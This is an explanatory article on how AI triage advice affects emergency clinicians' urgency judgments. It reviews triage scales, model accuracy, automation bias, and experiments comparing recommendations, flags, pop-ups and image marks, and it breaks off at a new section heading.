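# How the Framing of AI Triage Advice Shapes Clinicians' Judgments of Urgency

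## How patients are ranked by urgency and how a model's advice enters the decision

Triage is the sorting of patients by how soon they need care. In an emergency department, a nurse usually does this within minutes of a patient's arrival and assigns an acuity level, a number used to decide who goes straight to a bed and who sits in the waiting room. Some hospitals now also show the nurse a computer model's suggestion, but the nurse makes the final decision. Software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient during the decision is called decision support. Because a suggestion can correct or cause a nurse's error, it matters in practice how far clinicians follow it and whether its wording, prominence on the screen and timing change that.

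### From the front door to a level

In the United States, 94% of emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, according to its official manual, the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The index has five levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The nurse assigns a level by working through four decision points in a fixed order, stopping at the first or second for the sickest patients.

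Suppose a 59-year-old woman walks in with a headache and nausea. The nurse first asks whether she needs a lifesaving intervention at once, such as help with breathing or emergency drugs. She is talking and breathing normally, so she is not level 1. The nurse then asks whether she could deteriorate, is newly confused, or is in severe pain or distress. If any of these is true, she is generally level 2. If not, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resources she will use before she goes home or to a ward. All her blood tests together count as one kind, a CT scan counts as another, and tablets do not count. No resources means level 5, one kind means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. Last, the nurse checks her vital signs. In an adult, a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to reconsider the level.

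The woman's heart rate is 92 and her breathing rate is 18. She rates her pain at six out of ten, and she will need blood tests and a scan. That makes her level 3, unless the nurse already assigned her to level 2 at the second decision point. The handbook specifically mentions sudden, severe headache because it can mean bleeding around the brain (a subarachnoid haemorrhage). So the choice between level 2 and level 3 may depend on whether the nurse asks how quickly the pain began.

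Triage nurses have little time to assess each patient. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, report that nurses have three to five minutes to cover the complaint, vital signs and history. In *Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors*, a 2025 study of nurses in tertiary-care hospitals, the average was 1.41 minutes, compared with 2.6 to 5.9 minutes in earlier work. Interruptions also take up some of this time. Johnson, Gillespie and Vance (2018), in *How interruptions affect the triage process in the emergency department*, observed 118 triage interviews and recorded interruptions in 57% of them. Nurses stopped the assessment to deal with two-thirds of the interruptions.

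### What a wrong level costs, and how often it happens

Under-triage, which means rating a patient as less urgent than the case warrants, can delay care. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, studied 5,929 patients in 21 Californian emergency departments who turned out to have a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a torn aorta or a major heart attack. Nurses had put 39% of the haemorrhage patients at level 3. After adjustment for other differences, doctors ordered blood-pressure drugs for under-triaged haemorrhage patients 118 minutes after arrival, compared with 85 minutes for those given the correct level. However, they ordered the head scan only about two minutes later than for correctly triaged patients, and the evidence that early blood-pressure treatment helps is thin. Under-triaged patients with a torn aorta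 waited nine minutes longer for a scan order and 64 minutes longer to leave the department for definitive care. For heart attacks, the level made almost no difference, probably because nurses in these hospitals follow a protocol that gets suspected cases an electrocardiogram within minutes.

Over-triage is the opposite error, rating a patient as more urgent than the case warrants. It does that patient little harm, but it harms others when a bed or a scanner goes to someone who could have waited.

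Under-triage and over-triage are both common. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, applied one set of rules to 5.3 million adult visits in the same hospital system and classed 32.2% as mis-triaged: 3.3% under and 28.9% over. Few patients are critically ill, so the overall under-triage rate can be low even though nurses identified only 66% of those who were. The rates also varied about threefold between hospitals. Some level 3 patients were classed as under-triaged because they were given a critical drug. In roughly half of these cases the drug was concentrated glucose, and more than half of those patients were taking insulin or a similar diabetes medicine. Such medicines are often already listed in the patient's record, which is one reason to think software could help.

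These rates depend on hindsight. Sax and colleagues counted a level 3 patient as under-triaged if the patient later needed a critical drug or procedure, and a level 2 or 3 patient as over-triaged if fewer than two resources were enough. A nurse can therefore reason well from what is visible on arrival and still be counted as wrong. Other measures give different rates. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses assigned the right level 59% of the time, and one in which accuracy at the second decision point, which applies to the woman with the headache, was about 43%. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* (Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues, 2026) reports published mis-triage rates of 14.5% to 33% and notes that researchers have no agreed standard for a correct level. Counting deaths or intensive-care admissions, for example, would miss a patient with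 a kidney stone, who may be in agony and should not wait.

Unaided judgment is therefore not a gold standard. When a study scores nurses against a "right answer", its results also depend on who chose that answer.

### From vital signs to a suggestion on the screen

A triage model starts from facts that the nurse collects anyway: age, vital signs, the complaint, perhaps the medical history. One common type consists of gradient-boosted decision trees, which Sibilio and colleagues plan to use in seven Swiss departments. A decision tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions (is the patient over 55? is the heart rate above 100?) that ends in a number. The software builds many small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors that the earlier ones left. For a new patient it adds up the numbers, and a standard formula turns the sum *s* into a probability *p*:

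p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the model predicts critical illness, meaning intensive care, emergency surgery or death, and the sum starts at −3.0, a risk of about 5%. For the woman with the headache, age adds 0.6, the complaint adds 1.6 and a blood pressure of 178/100 adds 1.2. This brings the sum to 0.4 and the probability to 60%. These figures are invented, and in a real model the contributions do not separate so neatly, but the arithmetic is the same.

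A model's advice depends on what its developers trained it to predict. The basic Swiss model predicts the level that clinicians would assign, so it can reproduce their habits, including bad ones. A model trained on what later happened to patients avoids this problem but misses the patient with the kidney stone.

To turn a probability into a triage level, somebody has to set a threshold based on how much worse they judge a missed critical case to be than a needless escalation. If a miss is *k* times as bad, escalating is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 1 / (1 + k). With k = 3, the threshold is 25%, so the woman's 60% risk puts her at level 2. Most departments would probably consider a miss far worse than that. With k = 19, the threshold falls to 5%, and many more patients move up the queue.

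The hospital can then show the nurse the same 60% in several ways. A risk score gives the number itself. A descriptive flag marks the patient as high risk without recommending an action. A prescriptive recommendation names the level to assign, as a tool now used in three US emergency departments does. All of these use the same calculation, but they leave the nurse with different amounts to decide. A nurse who reads "60%" still has to decide what risk justifies level 2, while the advice "assign level 2" already includes the department's threshold, which the nurse may not notice.

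Framing is how information is presented, and a framing effect is a change in people's judgments when only the presentation changes. Comparing a score with a recommendation is a slightly imperfect test of framing because the two also differ in information: a clinician can't recover a score of 60% from "assign level 2". An experiment on crisis calls compared a flag with a recommendation, which comes closer to changing only the wording.

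### How accurate the models are in late 2026

Models that predict outcomes from structured data perform well. Ashour (2026) pooled four studies of adult emergency patients in a meta-analysis and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.874. The AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill than to a randomly chosen patient who did not; random guessing would score 0.5. The studies differed considerably, and the AUC in a new study could fall anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.92. In four studies that made a direct comparison, the models' AUCs were 0.065 to 0.120 higher than those of conventional methods.

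But the AUC summarizes performance across every possible threshold, while a department uses only one. In Ashour's scenarios, there would be 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. These figures are projections from assumed rates and thresholds, not observed results. Many of the underlying models also have not been properly tested on patients from outside the hospitals that supplied the training data.

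Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on the records of 76 real emergency patients. Their study, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, was led from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses, and other physicians graded the lists without knowing which came from a model. With only the information available at triage, o1 included the exact or a very close diagnosis in 51 cases (67.1%), compared with 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%) for the two physicians.

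That result is impressive, but it concerns diagnosis rather than urgency. Brodeur and colleagues themselves point out that emergency decisions often depend more on triage and immediate management than on diagnostic accuracy. A nurse can correctly judge that a patient cannot wait even when quite wrong about what the patient has. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey added that the task was to give a second opinion from text, not to make a decision in real time.

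*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) tested six language models on assigning the urgency level themselves: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The study measured agreement with the reference level by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which penalises an error by the square of its distance in levels. Given the complete record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70, with Claude highest. All six did worse when they received conversations between nurse and patient piece by piece. After the first four turns, in which the patient states the main complaint, more conversation brought no significant improvement. Deleting the opening changed the results, but deleting the later turns hardly did.

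The researchers also let each model choose when to commit to a level. On 50 conversations, the larger Gemma scored highest among the models at 0.295, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.215. Three expert clinicians, who tended to wait for more of the conversation, scored between 0.887 and 0.943. In the wider test, all six models made the worst kind of error by under-triaging level 1 patients.

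The size of this gap is uncertain. Software generated those 50 conversations from hospital records, and clinicians agreed almost perfectly on them. Studies of working nurses find far less agreement, so the scripts probably made the urgency level more obvious than patients do. The models' extended reasoning was off in the main runs, although turning it on did not remove the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released stronger models. Still, a model that scores well on finished records can do badly when a triage nurse would want its help.

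The quality of advice also varies by product. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, an assistant for consumers, under-triaged 51.6% of true emergencies. In the paper's own test, OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, erred towards caution. The advice a nurse receives in 2026 may be better or worse than her own judgment, depending on the model and on how much of the patient's record exists when the model runs.

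### Measuring the pull of advice

Average scores are weak evidence of whether clinicians defer to a model. In one comparison that Brodeur and colleagues report, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 41% on questions about managing patients, GPT-4 alone had 42%, and physicians with conventional resources had 34%. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, another expert the Science Media Centre consulted, took the closeness of the first two scores as a sign that doctors may unconsciously defer to the model. That may be true, but two groups can reach the same score with different answers, so a study has to follow individual decisions to detect deference.

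One of the two biases researchers look for in particular is automation bias, which means accepting automated output without enough checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on wrong advice, as when the model suggests level 4 for the woman with the headache and the nurse assigns it. In an error of omission, the clinician misses something because the system failed to flag it. Omissions are harder to study because nothing appears on the screen for the clinician to accept or reject.

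Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first estimate or piece of information received. Even without a model, a nurse can anchor on an ambulance crew's guess or on the word "headache". If she sees the model's number first and adjusts too little away from it, anchoring overlaps with automation bias. If she has already formed a view, she may anchor on her own first impression and give the model's advice too little weight.

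Three measures recur in the experiments. The first is adherence, which is how much more often clinicians choose an option when the model suggests it than when it does not. Researchers often express it as an odds ratio. If nurses assign level 2 to 60 of 100 patients when the model suggests it and to 30 of 100 comparable patients when it does not, the odds are 60/40 = 1.5 and 30/70 = 0.43, and the ratio is 3.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no influence. The patients must be comparable because, in ordinary hospital data, the model suggests level 2 for sicker patients, whom nurses would have put there anyway. Only random assignment of the advice can distinguish nurses who follow the model from nurses who would have made the same choice without it.

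The negative consultation rate measures how often a clinician changes a correct first judgment to a wrong one after wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research across several medical fields that put it at 6% to 11%. The rate depends on which cases are in the denominator. If a nurse judges 100 cases, is right at first in 60, gets wrong advice in 10 of those 60 and follows it in 4, the rate is 4% of all cases but 40% of the cases in which wrong advice could have caused this error.

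For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the nurse first puts the woman's risk of critical illness at 20%, the model's estimate is 60%, and the nurse settles on 40%. The weight is (40 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.5, meaning she moved halfway towards the advice. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it fully, and a negative weight means she moved in the opposite direction. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It also requires a first estimate made without the advice, and a tool that shows its suggestion from the start doesn't collect one. According to the research that Rosbach and colleagues review, people on average move about 30% of the way towards advice, and general practitioners who received an AI's estimates of cancer risk moved about 54%.

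Whether a weight of 0.5 is too high depends on how accurate the advice is. At the earlier 25% threshold, the nurse's own estimate of 20% means level 3 and her revised estimate of 40% means level 2, so the advice has changed what happens to the patient. If 60% of such patients do become critically ill, she has halved her error and should have moved further. If the true figure is 20%, she was right to begin with and the advice made her estimate less accurate. In general, when the advice is closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, no weight between 0 and 1 can leave her further from the truth than she started, so a high weight is a fault only when the advice is worse than her own estimate.

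Nobody knows the true risk of a single patient, so in practice the best weight depends on track records. If the errors of nurse and model are independent and neither leans systematically high or low, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

w = σₙ² / (σₙ² + σₘ²)

where σₙ is the typical size of the nurse's error and σₘ that of the model's. Equal accuracy gives 0.5. If the nurse's errors are typically twice as large as the model's, the best weight is 0.8, and if they are half as large it is 0.2. The independence is doubtful in triage, because both start from much the same vital signs. What the nurse can add is whatever the model lacks, such as the patient's colour, or the answer to the question about how fast the headache came on.

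A nurse who ignores the model stays at 20%, below the threshold, and sends the woman back to the waiting room. If the 60% was right, that is also an error, but the negative consultation rate will not include it.

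## Experiments on wording and prominence

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence that wording affects how far clinicians follow a model. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians by emailing hospital staff in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university mailing lists. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

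The researchers randomly varied the man's race (Caucasian or African-American) and religion (Muslim or not mentioned), so two participants could read the same call about different men. This let the researchers look for unequal treatment without deciding which calls warranted the police.

One group of clinicians decided without advice. The other four groups saw the output of GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had trained further for this task. A biased version suggested the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men, while an unbiased version suggested them equally often for everyone. Each of these four groups saw either a prescriptive recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", or a descriptive flag, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model's output was medical help, the recommendation groups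 read advice to send it and the flag groups saw no flag.

The table gives the clinicians' results as odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals. The two middle columns compare the odds of a police call between men of different races or religions. The last column gives adherence to the model's suggestions to call the police.

| Advice (number of clinicians) | African-American vs Caucasian | Muslim vs religion not mentioned | Adherence |
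|---|---|---|---|
| None (102) | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | – |
| Recommendation, unbiased model (87) | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) |
| Recommendation, biased model (90) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) |
| Flag, unbiased model (80) | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |
| Flag, biased model (79) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |

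Clinicians showed no detectable bias without advice. They called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men when given biased recommendations, but showed no clear disparity when given biased flags.

Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Suppose a clinician would call the police in 30% of cases without a recommendation from the model to do so. An odds ratio of 2.82 raises the odds from 0.43 to 1.21, a probability of about 55%. An odds ratio of 0.87 gives about 27%, so the biased flag had almost no effect. The 30% is an assumption, but any mid-range starting probability gives a similar contrast.

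Non-experts behaved similarly. Their adherence to the biased model was 3.82 for recommendations and 0.99 for flags, so clinical experience gave no obvious protection against biased advice. The non-expert data are slightly less trustworthy, however, because the researchers had to remove 2,347 duplicate responses from that group, compared with 15 from the clinicians.

### How well the numbers support the conclusion

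Adam and colleagues conclude that descriptive flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgment. They tested each group's odds ratio against 1, and the disparities were significant with biased recommendations but not with biased flags. However, a claim about wording requires a direct comparison of the two groups, because two odds ratios can be close together even when only one differs significantly from 1.

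The published intervals allow a rough one. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error (SE) of an odds ratio (OR) is the width of its 95% interval divided by 3.92. The gap between two groups, measured in standard errors, is then

z = (ln OR₁ − ln OR₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

A z above about 2 would be unusual if wording made no difference. For adherence to the biased model, the logarithms are 1.04 and −0.14 and the standard errors are 0.23 and 0.22, so z is about 3.8, a clear difference. For the disparity affecting Muslim men, z is about 2.2, moderate evidence of a difference. For African-American men, z is only about 1.2, so the experiment does not establish that flags reduced that disparity.

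For the unbiased model, adherence was 2.74 with recommendations and 1.57 with flags, a difference with a z of about 1.8. Starting again from 30%, a recommendation raises the probability of a police call to about 54%, and a flag raises it to about 40%. If that difference is real, flags also weaken the influence of advice that is worth following.

Adam and colleagues suggest that flags left clinicians room to use their judgment, since clinicians followed the unbiased flags and ignored the biased ones. This would be the ideal result, but the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 has a z of just under 2. The biased model also suggested calling the police more often overall, and the researchers acknowledge that clinicians may have found this frequency unreasonable. If so, clinicians may have ignored the flags because there were too many, rather than because they noticed the bias.

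The design comes close to isolating the effect of wording. The instructions already linked violence to a police call, so a flag for violence carried nearly the same information as a recommendation to call the police. But the two formats differed on the other calls. "Send medical help" may discourage a police call, while a missing flag is easy to overlook. The adherence of 2.82 may therefore reflect recommendations that encouraged police calls in some cases and discouraged them in others, whereas a flag could only encourage them.

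The setting also differs from triage. Participants had no time limit, and the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under five minutes. Participants chose between police and medical help, with no acuity level to assign or vital signs to check. A triage nurse who doubts a recommendation of level 2 can reassess the patient, which may make wording matter less, but the time pressure of a full waiting room could make it matter more.

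### Recommendations under a running clock

A smaller experiment with trauma specialists suggests the opposite. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 doctors and one nurse practitioner from six US health systems. Each worked through 12 simulated cases based on injured children and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or certain other urgent procedures. Participants listened to a description of each case that lasted about 90 seconds, and could answer until 30 seconds after it ended.

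Participants had no support in three cases. In another three, a screen collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal or worsening values. In the remaining six, the same screen also showed risk predictions and recommendations after the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the system and made three of each participant's 12 recommendations wrong. One participant's answers were lost to technical problems, which left 816 decisions about transfusion and brain surgery to analyse.

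Participants were more likely to be right with information and recommendations than with no support (odds ratio 1.80, interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone brought no significant improvement (1.26, interval 0.79 to 1.98). The direct comparison between the two forms of support gave an odds ratio of 1.44 with an interval of 0.96 to 2.14, so it is unclear whether the recommendations added anything.

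The timing of the answers is another reason for caution. The two screens were identical until the voice stopped, but when participants chose their final answer before then, they were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in cases with information alone. The recommendations had not yet appeared, so they can't have prompted those choices. They could still have affected the percentages, which exclude answers that participants changed after seeing a recommendation, but chance or easier cases may also account for part of the apparent benefit.

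Mastrianni and colleagues assigned wrong recommendations to 102 decisions. In 31 of these, participants had answered and moved on before the advice appeared. In the other 71, they ended with the right answer 36 times and the wrong answer 34 times, and ran out of time once. Counting all 34 wrong answers as automation bias would overstate it, because participants had already chosen 26 of them before the advice appeared. Of the other eight, two were switches from the right answer after seeing the advice, and six were first answers given after seeing it.

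So the bad advice could have caused at most eight of the 34 errors, although it may have reassured some participants who would otherwise have reconsidered. Participants received wrong advice after 31 correct early answers and abandoned two of those answers, a negative consultation rate of about 6% for these cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be several times higher.

Ignoring good advice accounted for more wrong answers. When a correct recommendation appeared after participants had chosen a wrong answer, they corrected 15 answers and kept 51. Twelve of the 35 participants reported ignoring the recommendations altogether. Some of them objected that they did not know how the system had been trained, which seems reasonable because its makers had deliberately told them nothing about it.

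Differences in the quality of the advice explain much of the conflict with the crisis-call experiment. Adam and colleagues measured how much bias a deliberately unfair model passed on to participants, so any wording that weakened its influence was bound to look better. In the trauma experiment, the recommendations were right 75% of the time and unaided participants about 56% of the time, so most would have done better by following the advice more often. A hospital cannot use either experiment to decide which wording is safer unless it knows how good its model is. The trauma study also had no flag condition, and its information screen organised the findings without offering a conclusion.

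### The closest later test

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication of the comparison between flags and recommendations. The closest study is a preregistered experiment on treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) randomized 228 US critical care physicians to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The advice on what to avoid is most like a descriptive flag, since it warned of high risk without recommending a treatment.

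Each physician chose treatments for four to six difficult cases, one of them without advice. Each case had 14 to 16 possible plans, which combined different amounts of fluid with drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had scored every plan beforehand without seeing the model's output, and the researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the top score.

The model was good on average but poor on these cases, where always following its recommended treatment would have led to an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. Even so, the group given a single recommendation chose optimally in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.9% for options to consider, 42.9% for options to avoid and 47.1% without advice. This result runs against the reasoning of the crisis-call experiment, which implies that prescriptive advice should do the most damage when the model performs poorly.

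The only statistically significant difference was between recommending a treatment and listing options to avoid. The apparent gain over no advice was not significant, so the experiment does not show that a poor model improves care. But it is evidence against the general rule that less prescriptive wording protects clinicians from bad advice.

Sivaraman and colleagues think physicians used the recommendation as a prompt to reconsider and then adjusted it. Physicians with advice chose the exact recommended plan more often than those without it (26.8% against 8.0%), and they did so about as much when the advice was poor as when it was good, which looks like ordinary over-reliance. But they chose neighbouring plans, one step away on the grid of fluids and drugs, less often than unaided physicians when the advice was good and somewhat more often when it was poor. The neighbouring plans they chose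 when the advice was poor were frequently optimal.

This explanation is plausible, but it comes from a secondary analysis of six cases. If the best plan in several of those cases happened to be close to the model's suggestion, a physician who simply moved part of the way towards the advice would have appeared to show good judgment. The same habit could have led to worse plans in other cases.

The number of choices also matters. A nurse assigning one of five acuity levels can choose a level between her own judgment and the model's recommendation, which isn't possible when the only options are the police and medical help. If she favours level 4 and the model recommends level 2, level 3 will feel like a sensible compromise, but it may still leave a critically ill patient in the waiting room.

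Like instructions, lists of options to avoid can pass on bad advice. When the model warned against a good treatment, physicians chose the treatments it listed only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice. In their comments, 23 participants said they would rather see what to do than what not to do.

### Scores, labels and supporting information

None of these experiments isolated a bare risk score. Adam and colleagues consider scores similar to flags, but they did not test this.

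*Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) points to one advantage of keeping the probabilities: a model that reports only its most likely diagnosis can understate a patient's risk. Consider again the 59-year-old woman with the headache, and suppose a model gives a 90% probability of migraine and a 10% probability of bleeding around the brain. Suppose also that 1% of patients with migraine and 60% of those with bleeding become critically ill. Her overall risk is

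0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.069

or about 7%. These figures are invented, but they show the problem. A screen that reads "migraine" suggests a risk of 1%, even though the model has picked the most likely diagnosis correctly. In a department that moves patients to level 2 when their risk exceeds 5%, the 7% would put her there and the word "migraine" would not.

A recommendation of level 2 based on the full 7% would avoid this error, so the problem is reporting the most likely diagnosis, not being prescriptive. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes a tool used in three US emergency departments that bases its recommendations on the risks of outcomes in this way. It estimates the risks of critical care, emergency surgery and admission, uses set thresholds to convert them into a recommended acuity level, and shows the nurse that level with reasons in plain language. Its advice is therefore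 closer to the trauma study's combination of information and recommendation than to the instruction alone in the crisis-call experiment.

Clinicians do not necessarily find a score easier to use than a recommendation. While designing their trauma display, Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed a physician who said that a label of medium risk would only raise the question "is it recommended, or is it not?" A score can also act as an implicit recommendation. One sepsis interface described in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) showed the predicted risk after the clinician selected a treatment and highlighted significant differences from the alternatives. A clinician could try several treatments and find the one with the lowest predicted risk without reading a recommendation.

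Even when a recommendation leaves accuracy unchanged, it can change the kind of error people make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 members of the British public word puzzles and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from a simulated system that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence without a recommendation. The researchers separated two quantities from signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgments:

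d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the proportion of real themes that people accepted, F is the proportion of false themes they accepted, and Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The sensitivity d′ measures how well people distinguish real themes from false ones. The criterion c measures how much evidence they need before accepting a theme, and a lower value means they need less.

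In triage, "yes" could mean moving a patient to level 2. One hypothetical nurse escalates 69% of critically ill patients and 16% of the others, while a second escalates 84% and 31%. Both have a d′ of 1.5, and they would be right equally often in a group with equal numbers of each kind of patient. But their criteria are 0.25 and −0.25, so the second nurse misses about half as many critically ill patients and raises almost twice as many false alarms.

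Benk and Miller found a shift in this direction. Recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 compared with no assistance, and adding an explanation to the recommendation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation did not change the criterion significantly, although people took longer (48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 with a recommendation alone). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The participants were not clinicians, and they solved word puzzles rather than assessing patients. Still, the experiment suggests that the trauma and sepsis studies could have missed a similar shift, because their main results are rates of correct decisions. In triage, a shift towards escalation might be welcome if a department misses too many critically ill patients.

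Supporting information can also persuade people of a wrong answer. Some of the trauma participants regarded the collected findings as more objective than the recommendations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) showed 46 dermatology physicians a model's answers to medical questions and the sources it cited. The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that no source supported the model, and in only 8 of 23 if they judged that one did. The sources may not have caused the whole difference, because the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

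### Pop-ups and icons

The best evidence on prominence comes from a trial that kept the model and its content the same and changed only the display. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) used a model that estimated the risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days for patients arriving at neurology clinics in Tennessee. When the risk was 2% or higher, the record system randomly assigned the visit to an interruptive alert, which opened a window on the screen, or to a passive icon in the patient's summary panel, which opened the same window when the clinician hovered over it.

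Clinicians chose to assess suicide risk in 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%) and in 12 of 307 with the icon (4%). The odds ratio, adjusted for differences between clinicians, was 17.7 (interval 6.4 to 48.8). This effect, measured in real clinics, is far larger than any in the wording experiments.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers recorded the decision, since they took it from clinicians' responses to the alert. A neurologist who asked about suicide without opening the window would not have been counted. The figures were 22% and 4% by a stricter measure, assessments documented in the medical record. Only 63 of the 121 decisions made through the pop-up led to a documented assessment, so some clinicians may have clicked "yes" to clear the screen. The rate of documented assessment in the same clinics was 8% a year earlier, before any alert. The pop-up probably increased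 screening, but the trial can't show whether this helped patients, because neither group had a recorded suicide attempt during the 30-day follow-up.

The result fits earlier work. *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Blecker, Pandya and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of recommending a heart failure drug, a pop-up and a sidebar notice. Walsh and colleagues list it among the studies in which interruption was more effective at changing behaviour.

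But pop-ups also take attention from other work, and clinicians who see too many may start dismissing them unread, a problem known as alert fatigue. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital clinicians described even helpful alerts as "good to know" but said the alerts often did not change what they did. They rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or learned anything new from them. The suicide alert appeared in only 8% of visits, but a triage recommendation appears for every patient, so making each one interruptive would add interruptions for nurses who already have too many.

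### Colour, marks on images and the permanent record

These displays often use colour, but its effect on clinicians is mostly unknown. The hospital system in *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool* marks patients at very high risk of delirium (sudden confusion) with a red icon and those at high risk with a yellow one. Patients at low risk get no symbol, so a nurse has to notice that it is missing to learn that the model rated them low risk, as with the missing flag on the crisis calls.

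Designers often combine colour with firm wording. The developers in *Assessment of 3 standards-based clinical decision support (CDS) tools* put their alerts under a bright yellow header and chose direct phrases such as "Please assess PE risk" (PE is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung) over statements that a risk "may be assessed". They wanted to increase compliance, whereas Adam and colleagues wanted to limit compliance with a bad model. Both groups seem to think that direct wording makes clinicians more likely to comply, though they differ on whether the advice should be followed.

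No experiment appears to have shown clinicians identical advice in different colours. Research outside medicine offers little support for a general effect. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a 2026 review, examined whether seeing red makes people perform worse on tests. In the main group of studies, 28 of 50 results showed no effect and seven were mixed. Newer experiments tend to change several things at once. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* tested red highlighting in reports on suspected AI-written essays, but the highlighted passages also carried wording that called for manual review. A hospital that colours its level 2 recommendations red may get more attention for them, but there is no good evidence of how much more, or of whether nurses then check the other patients less carefully.

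There is a little more evidence on marks on medical images. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and say whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The radiologists had no advice for the first reading. In the others, a sham AI labelled each image normal or abnormal and was wrong on 12 of them, calling four cancers normal and eight healthy chests abnormal. The researchers excluded one radiologist from the analysis because that person had seen through the cover story.

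The radiologists missed the four cancers that the sham AI called normal in 2.7% of readings without advice and 33.0% with it. They missed them in 20.7% of readings when the system also drew boxes around suspicious areas on the images it called abnormal. Images called normal had no boxes, so the boxes can't have pointed to these cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images and left more attention for these. But practice is another possible explanation, because the readings with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the X-rays for the fourth time.

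The experiment also varied whether the AI's result would be kept. The radiologists were told before one reading that it would stay in the patient's file, and before another that the researchers would delete it. For the eight healthy chests labelled abnormal, they ordered an unnecessary scan 86.0% of the time when the result would be kept and 80.5% when it would be deleted. Without advice, they still ordered one 51.4% of the time. The researchers presume that agreeing feels safer when a disagreement would be on record.

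That motive is believable, and several trauma participants also worried about overriding a documented recommendation. But the difference between keeping and deleting the result was only about two of the 40 decisions made by five radiologists reading eight images each. The radiologists also knew they were in a study and could not be sued over a missed cancer, so the pressure to agree could be considerably stronger in a working hospital.

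## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

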